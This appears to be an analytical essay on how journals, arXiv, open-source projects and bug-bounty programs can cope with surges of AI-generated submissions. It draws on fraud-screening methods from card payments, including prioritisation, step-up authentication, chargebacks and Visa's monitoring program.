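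The time per report matters just as much. Each report takes at least an hour, and if the average were two hours, reviewing the empty ones would take 30 full-time engineers instead of 15.

Other vendors are seeing similar growth. Dustin Childs of the security company TrendAI said its incoming reports had roughly tripled, according to CRN's *Microsoft Discloses ‘Monstrous’ Number Of Bugs As AI Discoveries Surge*. Many of these reports are valuable. Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million* that Microsoft paid a record $20 million to 562 researchers, or about $36,000 each on average.

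Suppose Microsoft had software that could close a quarter of the empty reports without human review, but would also wrongly close 1% of the others. It would save 600 hours a month and lose 76 reports that needed a fix. That would be worthwhile only if catching one of those reports were worth less than about eight hours of reviewers' time, which is hard to believe for any but the most trivial bugs. So the never-miss principle still makes sense for rejections.

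It doesn't help with the order of work, though. If 10,000 reports arrive each month and the team can check 9,000, the backlog grows by 1,000 a month. After six months, a team that works in order of arrival would take about three weeks to reach a new report, however serious the flaw. The team hasn't officially dismissed anything, but attackers have three weeks to find the same bug. Some organizations have responded by pausing their programs. A better response is to keep every plausible report and check the potentially severe ones first.

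### Dividing cases between a model and several analysts

It can also matter which reviewer gets which case. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) at Feedzai, a company that sells fraud-detection software, point out that a team can't send every case to its best analyst, so she should get the cases her colleagues are most likely to get wrong.

Suppose one editor judges 95% of manuscripts correctly, whether they are easy or hard. Her colleague judges 94% of the easy ones correctly but only 70% of the hard ones. There are 100 of each kind, and each editor can read 100. Together they make 189 correct decisions if the better editor takes the hard manuscripts, but 165 if she takes the easy ones.

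A system called DeCCaF makes this kind of assignment automatically. One model estimates the chance that a case is fraudulent. Another uses past decisions to estimate how likely each analyst is to be right about that case. A program then looks for the cheapest way to divide a batch of cases between the fraud model and the analysts without exceeding anyone's workload limit. Earlier methods generally needed every analyst to have judged every training case, which would waste a lot of their time. DeCCaF needs only one analyst's decision per case, which a team produces in its normal work.

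Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) tested DeCCaF on fraud alerts about bank account applications in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*. Nine synthetic analysts and a model each handled about a tenth of the alerts. DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average over six scenarios. In one scenario, the cost of errors per 100 alerts was equivalent to 4.6 missed frauds when the model decided alone, 4.0 when the team split the alerts at random, and 3.4 under DeCCaF. In another, DeCCaF did no better than random assignment.

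The analysts in *FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023) are synthetic because real data are scarce. The paper found only two public data sets with enough decisions by several identifiable people, one with 4,374 chest X-rays and the other with 1,471 tweets. The FiFAR data set has 50 fraud analysts and 300 test scenarios, which include absences and limits on how much each analyst can do in a batch. Some analysts mostly follow the model's score, and others are unfairly strict with older applicants.

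In both projects, a program generated each analyst's decisions by changing some of the correct answers. How often it changed them depended on the details of the application and, for most analysts, on the model's score. The mistakes therefore follow a stable pattern, which DeCCaF is designed to learn. But real analysts get tired, learn from colleagues and change their minds. The 8.4% shows that the method can work when reviewers' mistakes are predictable, but I wouldn't use it to forecast savings for a real team.

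Few journals could train such a system anyway. DeCCaF learned from about 2,900 past decisions per analyst, and a deputy editor who handles 250 manuscripts a year would need almost 12 years to make that many decisions. An editor in chief who knows her colleagues can probably get much of the benefit by giving the difficult statistics papers to a colleague who is good at statistics.

Sending the hardest cases to the best reviewers makes those reviewers look worse than they are. Alves and colleagues suggest occasionally giving every reviewer some randomly chosen cases, so that a manager can compare reviewers fairly.

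### When reviewers make mistakes

Because most unflagged manuscripts are good, even a small error rate among the journal's readers changes which manuscripts are most worth checking. If readers misjudge even 1% of manuscripts, good and bad alike, checking a flagged manuscript is worth more than checking an unflagged one. Above about 6.5%, checking unflagged manuscripts does more harm than good, and the journal should send them all straight to referees.

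A second reader can fix much of this. Suppose each reader is wrong 10% of the time, and the journal rejects an unflagged manuscript only if two readers independently decide it should. One reader would wrongly reject 10% of the good manuscripts, but two would wrongly reject only 1%. Checking an unflagged manuscript loses the journal 0.38 hours on average with one reader but saves 0.42 hours with two, even though more bad manuscripts get through and some manuscripts need another ten minutes. But readers who share a prejudice will tend to make the same mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller.

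Error rates can also change during the day. Alves, Sampaio and their coauthors note that even experts may make very different decisions on similar cases at different times. A reader who has just rejected thirty bad manuscripts may be too ready to reject the next one, or too tired to notice its merits. The journal can check for this by comparing error rates at the beginning and end of long sessions.

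A review team needs cases with known answers to count its readers' mistakes. It can plant these in the queue without telling readers which ones they are. A security team can use an old report that turned out to be real, with the identifying details changed. A journal can use past manuscripts if their authors agree, although readers may recognize the ones that were later published.

Measuring one reader's error rate with planted cases takes months. If she misjudges 3 out of 30, her true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 27%, so the journal can't tell whether it is above or below 6.5%. With 30 mistakes in 300, the range narrows to about 7–14%, but at 30 planted cases a month, reaching 300 would take ten months and 50 hours of reading. Pooling several readers' results is faster, and it is enough to decide whether first looks are working at all.

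Readers may also defer to the score. If the journal's reader saw each flag and always agreed with it, the reader would spend 32 hours on the 194 flagged manuscripts, and the journal would still reject all 14 good ones.

Hiding the score prevents this but also withholds useful information. Leitão and colleagues describe the score as one of several pieces of information that fraud analysts consider. A reasonable compromise is for readers to record a decision before seeing the score and then have a chance to change it. The journal can also hide the score for a random half of the manuscripts. If readers rescue many more good papers when they can't see the score, they are deferring to it too much when they can.

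### AI as the first reader

Software could also do the first review. Microsoft (2026) is introducing more automation to check the quality and severity of vulnerabilities, with human developers still involved. It has also tested an AI system that searches code for flaws. Microsoft reports that the system found all 21 flaws its testers had planted in a private program, with no false alarms, as well as 96% of the flaws Microsoft had confirmed over five years in one Windows component and all of those in another.

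These are impressive results, but finding flaws is a different job from judging a stranger's report. A system that found all 21 planted flaws could still have a true miss rate of more than 10%. Microsoft had already confirmed the older flaws, so the AI models' training data may have included descriptions of some of them. A better test for a first reader would run it on a few thousand past reports, both real and empty, and count how many real ones it would have closed.

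Code repositories are well placed to run that kind of test. Journals and funders can compare an AI reader only with past human decisions, so it could do well just by copying the habits of editors and panels. AI readers may also be too generous. At the ICLR conference, reviews with more AI involvement gave higher scores, although reviewers who used AI may have been more lenient anyway.

An AI reader costs almost nothing per manuscript, but that only slightly lowers the accuracy it needs. A ten-minute human look at one of the journal's unflagged manuscripts is worthwhile if the person is wrong less than 6.5% of the time. If the look were free, the limit would rise only to 8%, because nearly all the harm comes from rejecting good papers.

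An AI reader that is wrong 10% of the time therefore shouldn't reject unflagged manuscripts, but it can be very useful for deciding which ones a person should read. Suppose it reads all 806, and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the earlier test. It would mark 177 as doubtful, of which 108 are bad, and clear 629, of which 12 are bad. If the journal automatically rejected the doubtful ones, it would lose 69 good papers, worth more than 800 hours. A person could look at all 177 in about 30 hours.

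Adding the 194 flagged manuscripts makes 371 first looks, well within the journal's limit of 600. The 629 cleared manuscripts can go straight to referees, because their 2% chance of being bad is too low to justify even a ten-minute look. With accurate human readers, the journal's total loss, including time spent on first looks, would fall from about 457 hours to 134. Even a reader who is wrong 10% of the time would do more good than harm on the doubtful pile, since 61% of it is bad.

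The journal should still have someone read a random sample of the cleared manuscripts. Otherwise it wouldn't notice if the AI reader got worse, or if authors learned to manipulate it.

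## Asking doubtful submitters for more proof

When a reviewer checks a doubtful case, the institution pays for the work. Card companies often shift some of that work to the buyer by asking for *extra proof*, such as a one-time code from the bank, only in doubtful cases. Fraud teams call this step-up authentication.

### How 3-D Secure works

Online shops can get extra proof through 3-D Secure, a system that lets the issuer check a buyer before the shop requests authorization. For the €80 pair of shoes, it would work like this:

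1. The shop sends details of the purchase to the issuer through the card network. These include the card number and the amount, and often the device, the delivery address and the age of the customer's account with the shop.
2. The issuer's software compares the details with what the bank knows about the cardholder and estimates the risk.
3. If the risk is low, the issuer approves silently, and the buyer notices at most a short delay.
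4. Otherwise the issuer challenges her. It may ask her to approve the payment in the bank's app with a fingerprint, or to type in a code that it has texted to her.
5. The issuer sends back the result, and the shop attaches it to the ordinary authorization request. The issuer can still decline the payment, for example because the balance is too low.

If a cardholder disputes an authenticated payment as fraud, the loss shifts from the shop to the issuer, according to Stripe's guide to fraud management. This liability shift makes sense because the issuer has the cardholder's phone number and spending history, and the risk of loss gives it a reason to use them carefully. The shop still pays if the order never arrives.

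Stripe nevertheless advises shops to use 3-D Secure selectively, because the added steps can cost them sales to low-risk customers. It's hard to measure how many genuine buyers give up, since a buyer who closes the window looks the same to the shop as a thief who can't produce the code. A shop can at least calculate how many it can afford to lose. Let a be the share of genuine buyers who abandon a challenge, and s the share of thieves it stops. Leaving the liability shift aside, a challenge is better than approving the order outright when

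psL > (1 − p)aM

For the earlier $100 order, L is $95 and M is $20. If a challenge stops 90% of thieves and drives away 10% of genuine buyers, it is worthwhile when the fraud risk is between about 2.3% and 65%. Above that range, refusing the order is cheaper. A typical payment has a fraud risk of only 0.1%, so challenging every payment would be worthwhile only if fewer than one in 230 genuine buyers gave up.

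The liability shift removes the upper limit on how risky an order can be before the shop should refuse it without a challenge. If the issuer covers any fraud that gets past the challenge, the shop does better to challenge even a very risky order than to refuse it.

### Europe's authentication rule and its results

European law leaves banks less choice about when to challenge a customer. The European Banking Authority (EBA, 2025) says strong customer authentication has been a legal requirement since 2020. It requires two of three kinds of evidence: something the customer knows, such as a password; something she has, such as a phone; and something she is, such as a fingerprint. For online payments, the code this produces works only for one amount and one payee, so a thief can't use a stolen code to pay someone else.

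The rule exempts contactless and other small payments, repeat payments, and payments to merchants the customer has listed as trusted. Payment firms can also exempt remote payments of up to €500 that they judge to be low-risk, but only if their fraud rates are low. For cards, a firm needs a fraud rate of at most 0.13% to exempt payments of up to €100, and at most 0.01% to exempt payments of up to €500. A firm that skips the check is liable if the payment was unauthorized.

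The EBA and ECB's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* covers the European Economic Area (EEA), made up of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. In 2024, 64% of electronic card payments by value used strong authentication, but only 40% by number, mainly because people tap their cards in shops. Within the EEA, the fraud rate was twice as high for card payments without strong authentication as for those with it. When the merchant's bank was outside the EEA, the rate without strong authentication was three times as high by value and four times as high by number as the rate with it.

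These ratios are only a rough guide to how much the check helps. Firms are supposed to skip it for safer payments, which makes it look less effective than it is. Authenticated bank transfers even have a higher fraud rate than exempt ones, probably because many exempt transfers are between a customer's own accounts or use secure corporate systems, which thieves rarely target. Card fraud rates are 17 times higher for payments outside the EEA, where the law often doesn't require authentication, than for domestic ones, but distant merchants may also be riskier for other reasons.

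The exemptions have very different fraud rates:

| Reason for no strong authentication, remote card payments | Share of value lost to fraud, second half of 2024 |
|---|---|
| Customer had listed the merchant as trusted | 0.02% |
| Firm judged the payment low-risk | 0.08% |
| Low value | 0.11% |
| Merchant started the payment under an earlier agreement | 0.12% |
| Other, including payments outside the rule | 0.16% |

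The fraud rate across all remote card payments in 2024 was 0.091%, so the payments that firms exempted as low-risk were only slightly safer than average. The firms' models may well have picked safer payments, but skipping the check would then have cancelled most of the advantage. Fraud was much lower on payments exempted because the customer had listed the merchant as trusted, but few payments use that exemption, and its fraud rate was 0.19% in 2022.

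Fraud has also moved to cases that authentication can't stop. Criminals increasingly persuade people to send the money themselves, for example by posing as their bank. The customers' codes and fingerprints prove that they approved the payments, but not that they understood whom they were paying. Such manipulation accounted for 65% of the value of fraudulent bank transfers in 2023 and 74% in 2024. Because transfer fraud also grew by 24% overall, this implies that the value of fraud by manipulation rose from about €1.3 billion to almost €1.9 billion. Customers bore around 85% of all losses from transfer fraud.

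### What makes a good challenge

A good challenge is easy for an honest submitter, hard for someone who sends hundreds of submissions, and quick to check. It also asks for something that AI can't easily supply. A code sent to the cardholder's phone meets all four conditions. She can enter it in a few seconds, a thief with 500 stolen cards would need access to 500 people's phones, and a computer can check each code instantly. A language model can't receive her text messages, although it might help someone persuade her to reveal the code.

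Submissions are harder to challenge than payments. If a cardholder meant to make a purchase, the payment isn't fraudulent, so proof of her consent is nearly all the screener needs. But proof that a professor sent a manuscript doesn't show that it's worth reviewing.

| Extra proof | Effort for an honest submitter | Effort for someone sending 100 | What AI can supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trusted person's recommendation | An email, if she knows someone | Little more, if one recommendation covers them all | A persuasive request and a plausible draft |
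| A demonstration of a software flaw | Small, if she has already triggered it | 100 working demonstrations | A real demonstration, if it finds a real flaw |
| Agreement on a change before the code | A paragraph | 100 paragraphs | The whole text |
| A short first-stage proposal | A few days | 100 short texts | Most of the text |
| A live interview | An hour or two | 100 interviews | Answers during a video call |
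| An identity check | Minutes, with the right documents | Nothing extra under one name | Fake documents and faces |

AI has most clearly weakened the checks that ask for more writing. A cover letter or an explanation "in your own words" used to show that someone had spent time on a submission. A model can now write both and answer a maintainer's follow-up questions. Image puzzles meant to distinguish people from software have also become much less reliable.

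An intake point can test a proposed challenge by giving it to a current model along with a bad submission. If the model passes in a few minutes, the challenge will mostly delay people who don't use AI. The test needs repeating when stronger models come out.

### arXiv's endorsement rule

Until January 21, 2026, new authors could submit to arXiv with just an email address from a university or another reputable research institution. First-time submitters now need an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field (Jones, 2026). People who have already posted in the same section are exempt. Ralph Wijers, who chairs arXiv's editorial council, said the main aim was to discourage "very junior, unskilled people" from sending rubbish (quoted in Library Learning Space, 2026).

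Some newcomers still pass without being asked for more proof. In mathematics, for example, arXiv may endorse someone automatically if she has an institutional email address and has claimed a paper that a co-author submitted (*Math Endorsement*). A doctoral student who has already written a paper with her supervisor may never notice the endorsement rule.

Other newcomers have to find an endorser, who must have enough fairly recent arXiv papers in the field. The endorser doesn't have to review the work, but arXiv asks her to either know the author or see the paper, and to check whether it suits the subject. Knowing the author is the better basis for an endorsement, because it gives the endorser information that arXiv's moderators lack. An endorser who only skims a draft has as much trouble as the moderators recognizing polished nonsense.

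The rule also moves some of the screening work to people outside arXiv. Monperrus, a software researcher, gets a growing number of endorsement requests and attributes part of the increase to generative AI. In *ArXiv Endorsement Protocol*, he asks strangers for a LinkedIn profile with a verified identity and a complete draft, which he skims and runs through an AI review. At least one astronomer refuses all requests because he has no time to sort through them.

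ArXiv's endorsement requirement does little against people who send large numbers of papers. A bank can challenge each suspicious payment, but an arXiv author needs an endorsement only for her first paper in a field, so someone who wants to send 50 bad papers in that field has to persuade only one endorser.

That is one reason the record number of submissions in September 2026, eight months after the change, isn't good evidence that the rule failed. Most of those papers may have come from people who didn't need an endorsement. Better evidence would be how often moderators rejected first papers before and after January, and how many newcomers began a submission but never finished it. However, arXiv added a threat of one-year bans in May and a volume limit in October, according to Gault, so endorsement clearly wasn't enough by itself.

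### Vouching for code contributors

Mitchell Hashimoto, who created the terminal program Ghostty, released Vouch, a similar system for software projects, in February 2026. Willison (2026), in *7th February 2026*, explains that newcomers can contribute once someone the project already trusts vouches for them, for example by commenting on GitHub. Contributors can also "denounce" a very bad user, which blocks that user. According to Vouch's documentation, reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, each project decides whom to vouch for and what happens to people who are vouched for or denounced.

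A project can make things easy for good newcomers by vouching for anyone who has written two sensible comments on a bug. A stricter project might vouch only for people a maintainer has met. The first policy is friendlier, but a language model can meet its requirement too.

Projects can also combine their lists, according to It's FOSS's *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem*. This could spare good contributors from proving themselves again in every project. In *Show HN*, rosslazer announced an index that collects these lists from across GitHub and scores each person, giving more weight to vouches from popular projects. The next planned step was to let projects use the scores to approve contributors automatically.

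Automatic approval would make a careless vouch much more harmful. If a popular project vouches for someone who fixed three spelling mistakes, another project might accept that person's changes to its encryption code without checking what the vouch was for. The index could also favor contributors to famous projects over equally good contributors to obscure ones.

Neither endorsement nor vouching has a proper liability shift. An issuer that wrongly approves a thief usually pays for the mistake, but when an arXiv endorser approves someone who sends rubbish, the moderators lose the time. arXiv can suspend people's right to endorse, which gives them some reason to be careful. A project could do something similar by recording who vouched for whom and ignoring future vouches from people whose judgment has been poor.

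A project that adopts Vouch should track both the share of pull requests it merges and the number of first-time contributors. The share merged could improve simply because good newcomers have stopped coming.

### Working demonstrations and agreed issues

A working demonstration is the best challenge for many security reports, as well as being useful for scoring them. The maintainer can provide a standard copy of the program in an isolated environment and ask for an input that makes it fail. Software runs the input and records what happens, and a person reads the report only if the failure looks real. AI can produce a working demonstration too, but only by finding a real flaw, which the maintainer would want reported. RedMonk, a firm that studies software developers, gives the example of Joshua Rogers, who used AI-assisted tools to compile a long list of possible problems in curl that led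 to about fifty fixes.

Suppose a project gets 100 reports, 15 of them real, and each bogus one wastes five hours. Requiring a demonstration might stop 75 of the 85 bogus reports but also 3 real ones. The project would save 375 hours, so the requirement would be worthwhile if each missed flaw did less harm than 125 hours of wasted work.

Some flaws are hard to demonstrate, such as a weakness in a design or an error that appears only when two operations happen at the same instant. Others may take an expert days to turn into a working attack. Reports of these flaws should go into a slower queue instead of being rejected.

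For ordinary code changes, some projects ask contributors to open an issue describing the problem and their proposed fix, and to write the code only after a maintainer accepts the idea. RedMonk reports that Ghostty began requiring contributors to disclose AI use in August 2025, and in January 2026 restricted outsiders to using AI only for accepted issues. Hashimoto, whose maintainers use AI daily, called the policy "an anti-idiot stance" rather than an anti-AI one.

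Agreeing on an issue first can save both sides a lot of work on changes nobody wants, but it doesn't prove that the contributor can make the change. Craig McLuckie of the software company Stacklok told RedMonk that when his team marks an issue as suitable for beginners, poor AI-written code arrives within 24 hours. Steve Ruiz, founder of the drawing-software project tldraw, used AI to turn hasty notes into issues, some of which were wrong, and outsiders' AI tools then wrote code to fix the problems those issues described. tldraw now automatically closes all pull requests from outsiders.

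An accepted issue is therefore more useful if the maintainer also names the person who may work on it. Otherwise, an accepted issue of one paragraph can attract 30 pull requests from people who took no part in the discussion.

### Short proposals, interviews and identity checks

Some funders ask for a short outline first and invite only the best applicants to write a full proposal. Reviewing 1,000 full proposals at six hours each would take 6,000 hours. If reviewers instead spent one hour on each of 1,000 outlines and invited 250 full proposals, they would need only 2,500 hours. The shorter application would probably attract more applicants, but a funder that still invited 250 proposals would save time as long as it received fewer than 4,500 outlines.

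Asking for a two-page outline first saves reviewers time but proves little about the applicant. An outline is even easier for AI to write than a full proposal, and it leaves out many of the details that would expose a weak plan. With so little to judge, reviewers may also fall back on reputation, which would favor famous applicants. Hiding applicants' names would help, but it would also prevent reviewers from considering their records.

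An interview is a better challenge because one person can't attend a hundred of them at once. An applicant who has thought through her project should be able to say why she rejected the obvious alternative method, even if AI wrote her proposal. A 20-minute interview with three experts takes an hour of expert time, so interviewing all 7,710 applicants in the latest ERC Starting Grant round would take 7,710 hours. Interviewing only the 600 closest to the funding line would take 600 hours.

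In a video interview, an applicant can use software that listens to the questions and displays answers. Meeting in person prevents most of this, but travel is expensive, and some applicants can't get visas. Live interviews also tend to reward confident speakers. Asking the applicant to work through a small change to her own plan is probably fairer than asking for a polished presentation, since it tests what she understands.

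An identity check is mainly useful for enforcing other rules. A limit of two papers a month means little if someone can open ten accounts, and an identity check can link all ten to one person. But a real name doesn't make a submission any better. AI can also produce convincing images of documents and faces, so a check that relies on an uploaded photo is weaker than it used to be. (Identity schemes for AI agents raise further problems.)

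### Does extra proof favor the well connected?

In *Open Letter* (2026), an independent researcher argues that arXiv's endorsement rule puts some groups at a structural disadvantage. The researcher disclosed a disability and asked for an accommodation, and arXiv reportedly replied that "we cannot make exceptions". The researcher proposes letting such authors submit provisionally, with arXiv staff able to review the case. This is only one side's account of one exchange, but getting an endorsement is hard for anyone without a supervisor or colleagues in the field.

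The usual reply is that most people never face a challenge if the screener challenges only doubtful cases. To see how much this helps, consider the invented journal, which receives 500 manuscripts a month from newcomers, half of them bad. Suppose 80% of newcomers with bad manuscripts would fail to get an endorsement, as would 20% of those with good ones. The journal could ask every newcomer for an endorsement, or only those whose manuscripts show a warning sign, which appears in 60% of the bad manuscripts and 30% of the good ones.

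| | All newcomers | Only those with the warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Good authors challenged | 250 | 75 |
| Good manuscripts lost | 50 | 15 |
| Bad manuscripts stopped | 200 | 120 |
| Net hours saved, if M is 12 | 600 | 540 |

The selective challenge saves almost as many hours and loses 35 fewer good manuscripts. It is better overall if the journal is willing to spend more than about 14 hours to avoid losing one good manuscript. The journal probably should be, since such a loss may set a newcomer back by months.

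But the 15 good authors who fail are unlikely to be a random sample. Suppose 50 of the 75 challenged authors have a supervisor who endorses them the same day, and the other 25 work alone. All 15 failures could then come from those 25, a failure rate of 60%. Challenging authors selectively harms fewer people, but it is no fairer to those who lack contacts. It could even be less fair if the warning sign is something like a private email address, because the journal would then be challenging people for working alone.

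The best remedy is to accept more than one kind of proof. An author without an endorser could provide her data and code, or answer questions about her method in a short call. Banks face the same problem when a customer has no smartphone, and can solve it by providing a small device that generates codes. If half of the 15 authors passed by another route, the journal would recover seven or eight good manuscripts a month, worth about 90 hours. The extra route would therefore be worthwhile if checking the alternative proofs took less than 90 hours a month, even without counting the benefit to authors.

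## Charging the cost of bad submissions back to their source

Requiring extra proof makes a submitter do some work before anyone reads her submission. Card companies also impose a cost afterward, usually by taking the money back from the merchant when a payment turns out to be fraudulent. Few organizations that take submissions do anything similar. Someone who sends a worthless manuscript or bug report loses almost nothing when it is rejected, even if a reviewer spent a whole day finding out that it was worthless.

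### From dispute to decision

Suppose a thief orders the €80 shoes with a stolen card number. The cardholder sees the charge on her statement and tells her bank that she didn't make it. Under Visa's rules she usually has up to 120 days to do this, according to the *Chargeback Rules Knowledge Guide* from Chargebacks911, a company that handles disputes for merchants. ClearSale's *Understanding Visa Chargeback Time Limits* notes that this period can start on the expected delivery date instead of the payment date. Chargeflow gives a limit of 540 days for some delayed deliveries, such as travel.

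Her bank files the dispute under a reason code, which identifies what went wrong. SeamlessChex lists four families of Visa codes: fraud, authorization problems, processing errors and consumer disputes, such as goods that never arrived. The code determines what the bank must ask the cardholder and whether she can dispute the payment, according to ServiceNow's *Reason codes supported in Dispute Rules Content Pack for Visa* (2024).

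The acquirer then takes the €80 back from the shop. The shop has 30 days to answer at each stage, with evidence such as a delivery record or earlier undisputed orders from the same device. If it misses the deadline, it loses no matter how good its evidence is. If the two sides still disagree, either has 10 days to ask Visa for a ruling. Visa charges $600 for a ruling. If the loser pays that fee, a shop fighting over $100 should ask only when it is at least 86% sure of winning.

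Merchants win 44.6% of the disputes they fight but recover only 10.7% of all chargebacks, according to survey figures in Redo's *Chargeback statistics for 2026, with a named source for every number*. The two figures are consistent if merchants contest only about a quarter of their chargebacks.

The merchant normally bears the loss from fraud, unless 3-D Secure has shifted it to the issuer. This gives the merchant a reason to screen orders. If banks absorbed all fraud losses, the shop in the earlier example would earn its $20 margin on a $100 order even when a thief placed it. With a chargeback, the shop instead loses $95 on that order, which is the loss used to set its 17% threshold. The shop is also well placed to prevent fraud because it sees the delivery address and how the customer behaved on its site.

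### When the cardholder is wrong

Some disputes come from cardholders who did make the purchase. The industry calls this first-party misuse or friendly fraud, though the cardholder isn't always dishonest. Witten explains in *Quantifying the challenge of Friendly Fraud* that customers often don't recognize a charge or have forgotten it.

Estimates of how common this is range from about a sixth of disputes to nearly half. Merchants in the Merchant Risk Council survey put the share at 17%, down from 20% in each of the two previous years. The figure for North America was 21%, so part of the fall may come from the larger share of European merchants in the latest sample. Juniper Research puts false disputes at 22% of all chargebacks in 2026, according to Redo. Chargebacks911 got 43.8% from its own survey of about 250 merchants, according to Digital Transactions' *Nearly 44% of Chargebacks Are Labeled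 Friendly Fraud, Finds a Chargebacks911 Report* (2026).

The best available estimate is probably the Merchant Risk Council's, which is that customers are lying in roughly one fraud dispute in six. Its survey is much larger than Chargebacks911's, and Chargebacks911 earns its money by contesting such disputes. But the survey's sponsors also sell dispute tools, and merchants can only guess which customers are lying.

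Resolving one of these disputes costs a merchant $82 on average, so a shop may refund a $50 order even when it is sure the customer is lying. An intake point that charges people for bad submissions should also expect some of its accusations to be wrong, and some of the accused to give up because defending themselves costs more than the penalty.

### Visa's monitoring program

A chargeback settles one payment. Visa also watches each merchant's overall record, and that of the acquirer that let the merchant accept cards. Its rules are in a fact sheet from Visa on the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program, which uses this monthly ratio for payments made without the card present, such as online orders:

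ratio = (fraud reports + disputes) / settled payments

A fraud report is an issuer's notice to Visa that a payment was fraudulent. It is separate from the dispute, so one stolen-card payment can count twice. Some disputes that the merchant settles early don't count, which rewards merchants for fixing mistakes quickly. An intake point could copy this by letting authors withdraw a flawed submission without penalty before a reviewer starts on it.

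Until April 2026, Visa considered a merchant's ratio excessive at 2.2% in most regions. On April 1 it cut the threshold to 1.5% in the United States, Canada, the EU and the Asia-Pacific region. To be considered excessive, a merchant must also have at least 1,500 fraud reports and disputes combined in the month.

Suppose a merchant settles 200,000 online payments in a month and has 3,200 cases. Its ratio is 1.6%, which would have been acceptable in March but is now excessive. The payment company Checkout.com gives the fee as $8 a case in *Update to the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program (VAMP)*, so the month's charge is

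3,200 × $8 = $25,600

A merchant pays no fee for its first breach in 12 months. After that, the sharp threshold gives it a strong incentive to prevent cases. With 201 fewer cases, this merchant would have been just under 1.5% and paid nothing, saving about $127 per prevented case in fees alone.

The thresholds for acquirers are much lower. Visa classes an acquirer as "above standard" at 0.5% and "excessive" at 0.7%, measured across all its merchants. An acquirer's many good merchants offset its worst ones in this average, so it would hardly ever reach a limit of 1.5%.

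Suppose an acquirer handles 10 million payments a month with 48,000 cases, or 0.48%. If it takes on the merchant above, it will have 51,200 cases in 10.2 million payments, or 0.502%, which puts it over the limit. Checkout.com gives the fee at that level as $4 a case. That comes to $12,800 a month for the new merchant's cases alone, or $204,800 if Visa charges for the whole portfolio.

The most important part of the system is that the acquirer is responsible for the merchants it admits. This gives it a reason to investigate a business before opening an account, hold back some of a risky merchant's income, and drop merchants who don't improve. It also has to pay attention to small merchants. A shop with 20,000 payments and 1,000 cases has a very high ratio of 5%, and although it has too few cases to reach Visa's merchant threshold, those cases still raise the acquirer's ratio.

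### Who could play each part at an intake point

| Card payments | Possible counterpart |
|---|---|
| Cardholder who disputes a payment | Reviewer or reader who reports a bad submission |
| Reason code | Published list of faults that anyone can check |
| Merchant's evidence | Author's reply, such as a copy of a source that the journal couldn't find |
| Money taken from the merchant | Lost deposit or suspension |
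| Visa's ruling | Decision by someone who didn't review the submission |
| Acquirer | University, employer or platform that admitted the submitter |

The money and the acquirer are the parts of the payment system that are hardest to replace for submissions. An acquirer can keep some of a merchant's income because that income passes through it, but most submitters have no money on deposit. An acquirer is also liable by contract, whereas a university whose professor sends a bad manuscript has usually promised the journal nothing.

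### arXiv's one-year ban

arXiv found a penalty that needs no deposit. In May 2026, Thomas Dietterich announced one-year bans for authors whose papers contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check a language model's output, such as invented references. His reasoning, quoted by 404 Media, was that with such evidence "we can't trust anything in the paper". Like a reason code, the standard limits accusations to specific faults.

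According to CERN Courier (2026), a case can start when software flags a suspect paper or when a reader complains about one that arXiv has already posted. arXiv then judges the evidence, and authors can appeal.

Dietterich said that after the year ended, arXiv would take an author's papers only once a reputable peer-reviewed venue had accepted them. In July, arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, described a somewhat milder practice. The author asks for reinstatement, and arXiv requires peer-reviewed work only in some cases, typically for three papers. Even that could mean a long wait in a field where reviewing a paper takes most of a year.

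The main criticism is that arXiv can't enforce the ban. Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, raised this in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). He cited an estimate that authors will post thousands of manuscripts with invented references on arXiv every year. He argued that judging every case and answering every appeal would be onerous, but that authors will have little reason to check their references if arXiv pursues only a few cases.

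A hypothetical example suggests that he is right about careless authors but less so about prolific ones. Suppose 3,000 papers a year contain made-up references, and each case takes two hours to pursue. Pursuing them all would take 6,000 hours a year, more than three full-time jobs. If arXiv pursued one in ten at random, an author with one such paper would have a 10% chance of being banned, but an author with 20 would have an 88% chance.

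Anna Abalkina of the Free University of Berlin welcomed the ban as a measure aimed mainly at paper mills. But a mill sells authorship to many customers, so banning one of them may not hurt the mill if it would never have used that customer's name again.

The ban can also punish people who did nothing careless. arXiv typically holds all co-authors jointly responsible, as long as they agreed to be authors. If one arXiv paper in 277 had an invented reference, as in the biomedical audit, and arXiv caught every case, someone with ten papers a year would face about a 3.5% annual risk of a ban, perhaps because of a paragraph a colleague pasted in. Joint responsibility gives every author a reason to check the references, but a year without arXiv may hurt a doctoral student far more than the professor who made the mistake.

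arXiv treats very large teams differently. If someone posts an offending paper in the name of a collaboration with thousands of members, arXiv leaves it to the collaboration to identify and sanction the person responsible, though it may suspend that person too. The collaboration therefore acts somewhat like an acquirer. Smaller teams could get similar treatment if they kept a version history that showed who wrote each section.

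### Removing the payoff at curl and Google

A ban penalizes bad submitters. A program that pays for bug reports can instead stop paying, which removes the financial incentive for everyone.

curl used to pay about $500 for a minor flaw and almost $5,000 for a serious one. Stenberg (2024), in *curl bug-bounty stats*, counted 477 reports, of which 15.4% described real vulnerabilities, and total rewards of $84,260, or $1,220 per vulnerability. The average report had therefore earned about $177. With fewer than 5% of reports valid in 2025, the same average reward would have brought the figure down to at most $61. That is poor pay for a day's research but attractive for a few minutes with a chatbot.

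Stenberg announced the end of the bounty in late January 2026, and it closed on February 1. curl also moved its reports from HackerOne, a platform for security reports, to GitHub. By late February the flow of reports had "dried out substantially", but Stenberg (2026), in *curl security moves again*, wasn't sure whether this was because the bounty had ended or because reports had moved to GitHub. curl returned to HackerOne on March 1, still without rewards.

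The number of reports then rose to about twice the 2025 rate, and the share of valid ones recovered, as described earlier. The end of the bounty probably doesn't explain the recovery. When someone asked Stenberg what curl had changed, he answered, posting as bagder, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed".

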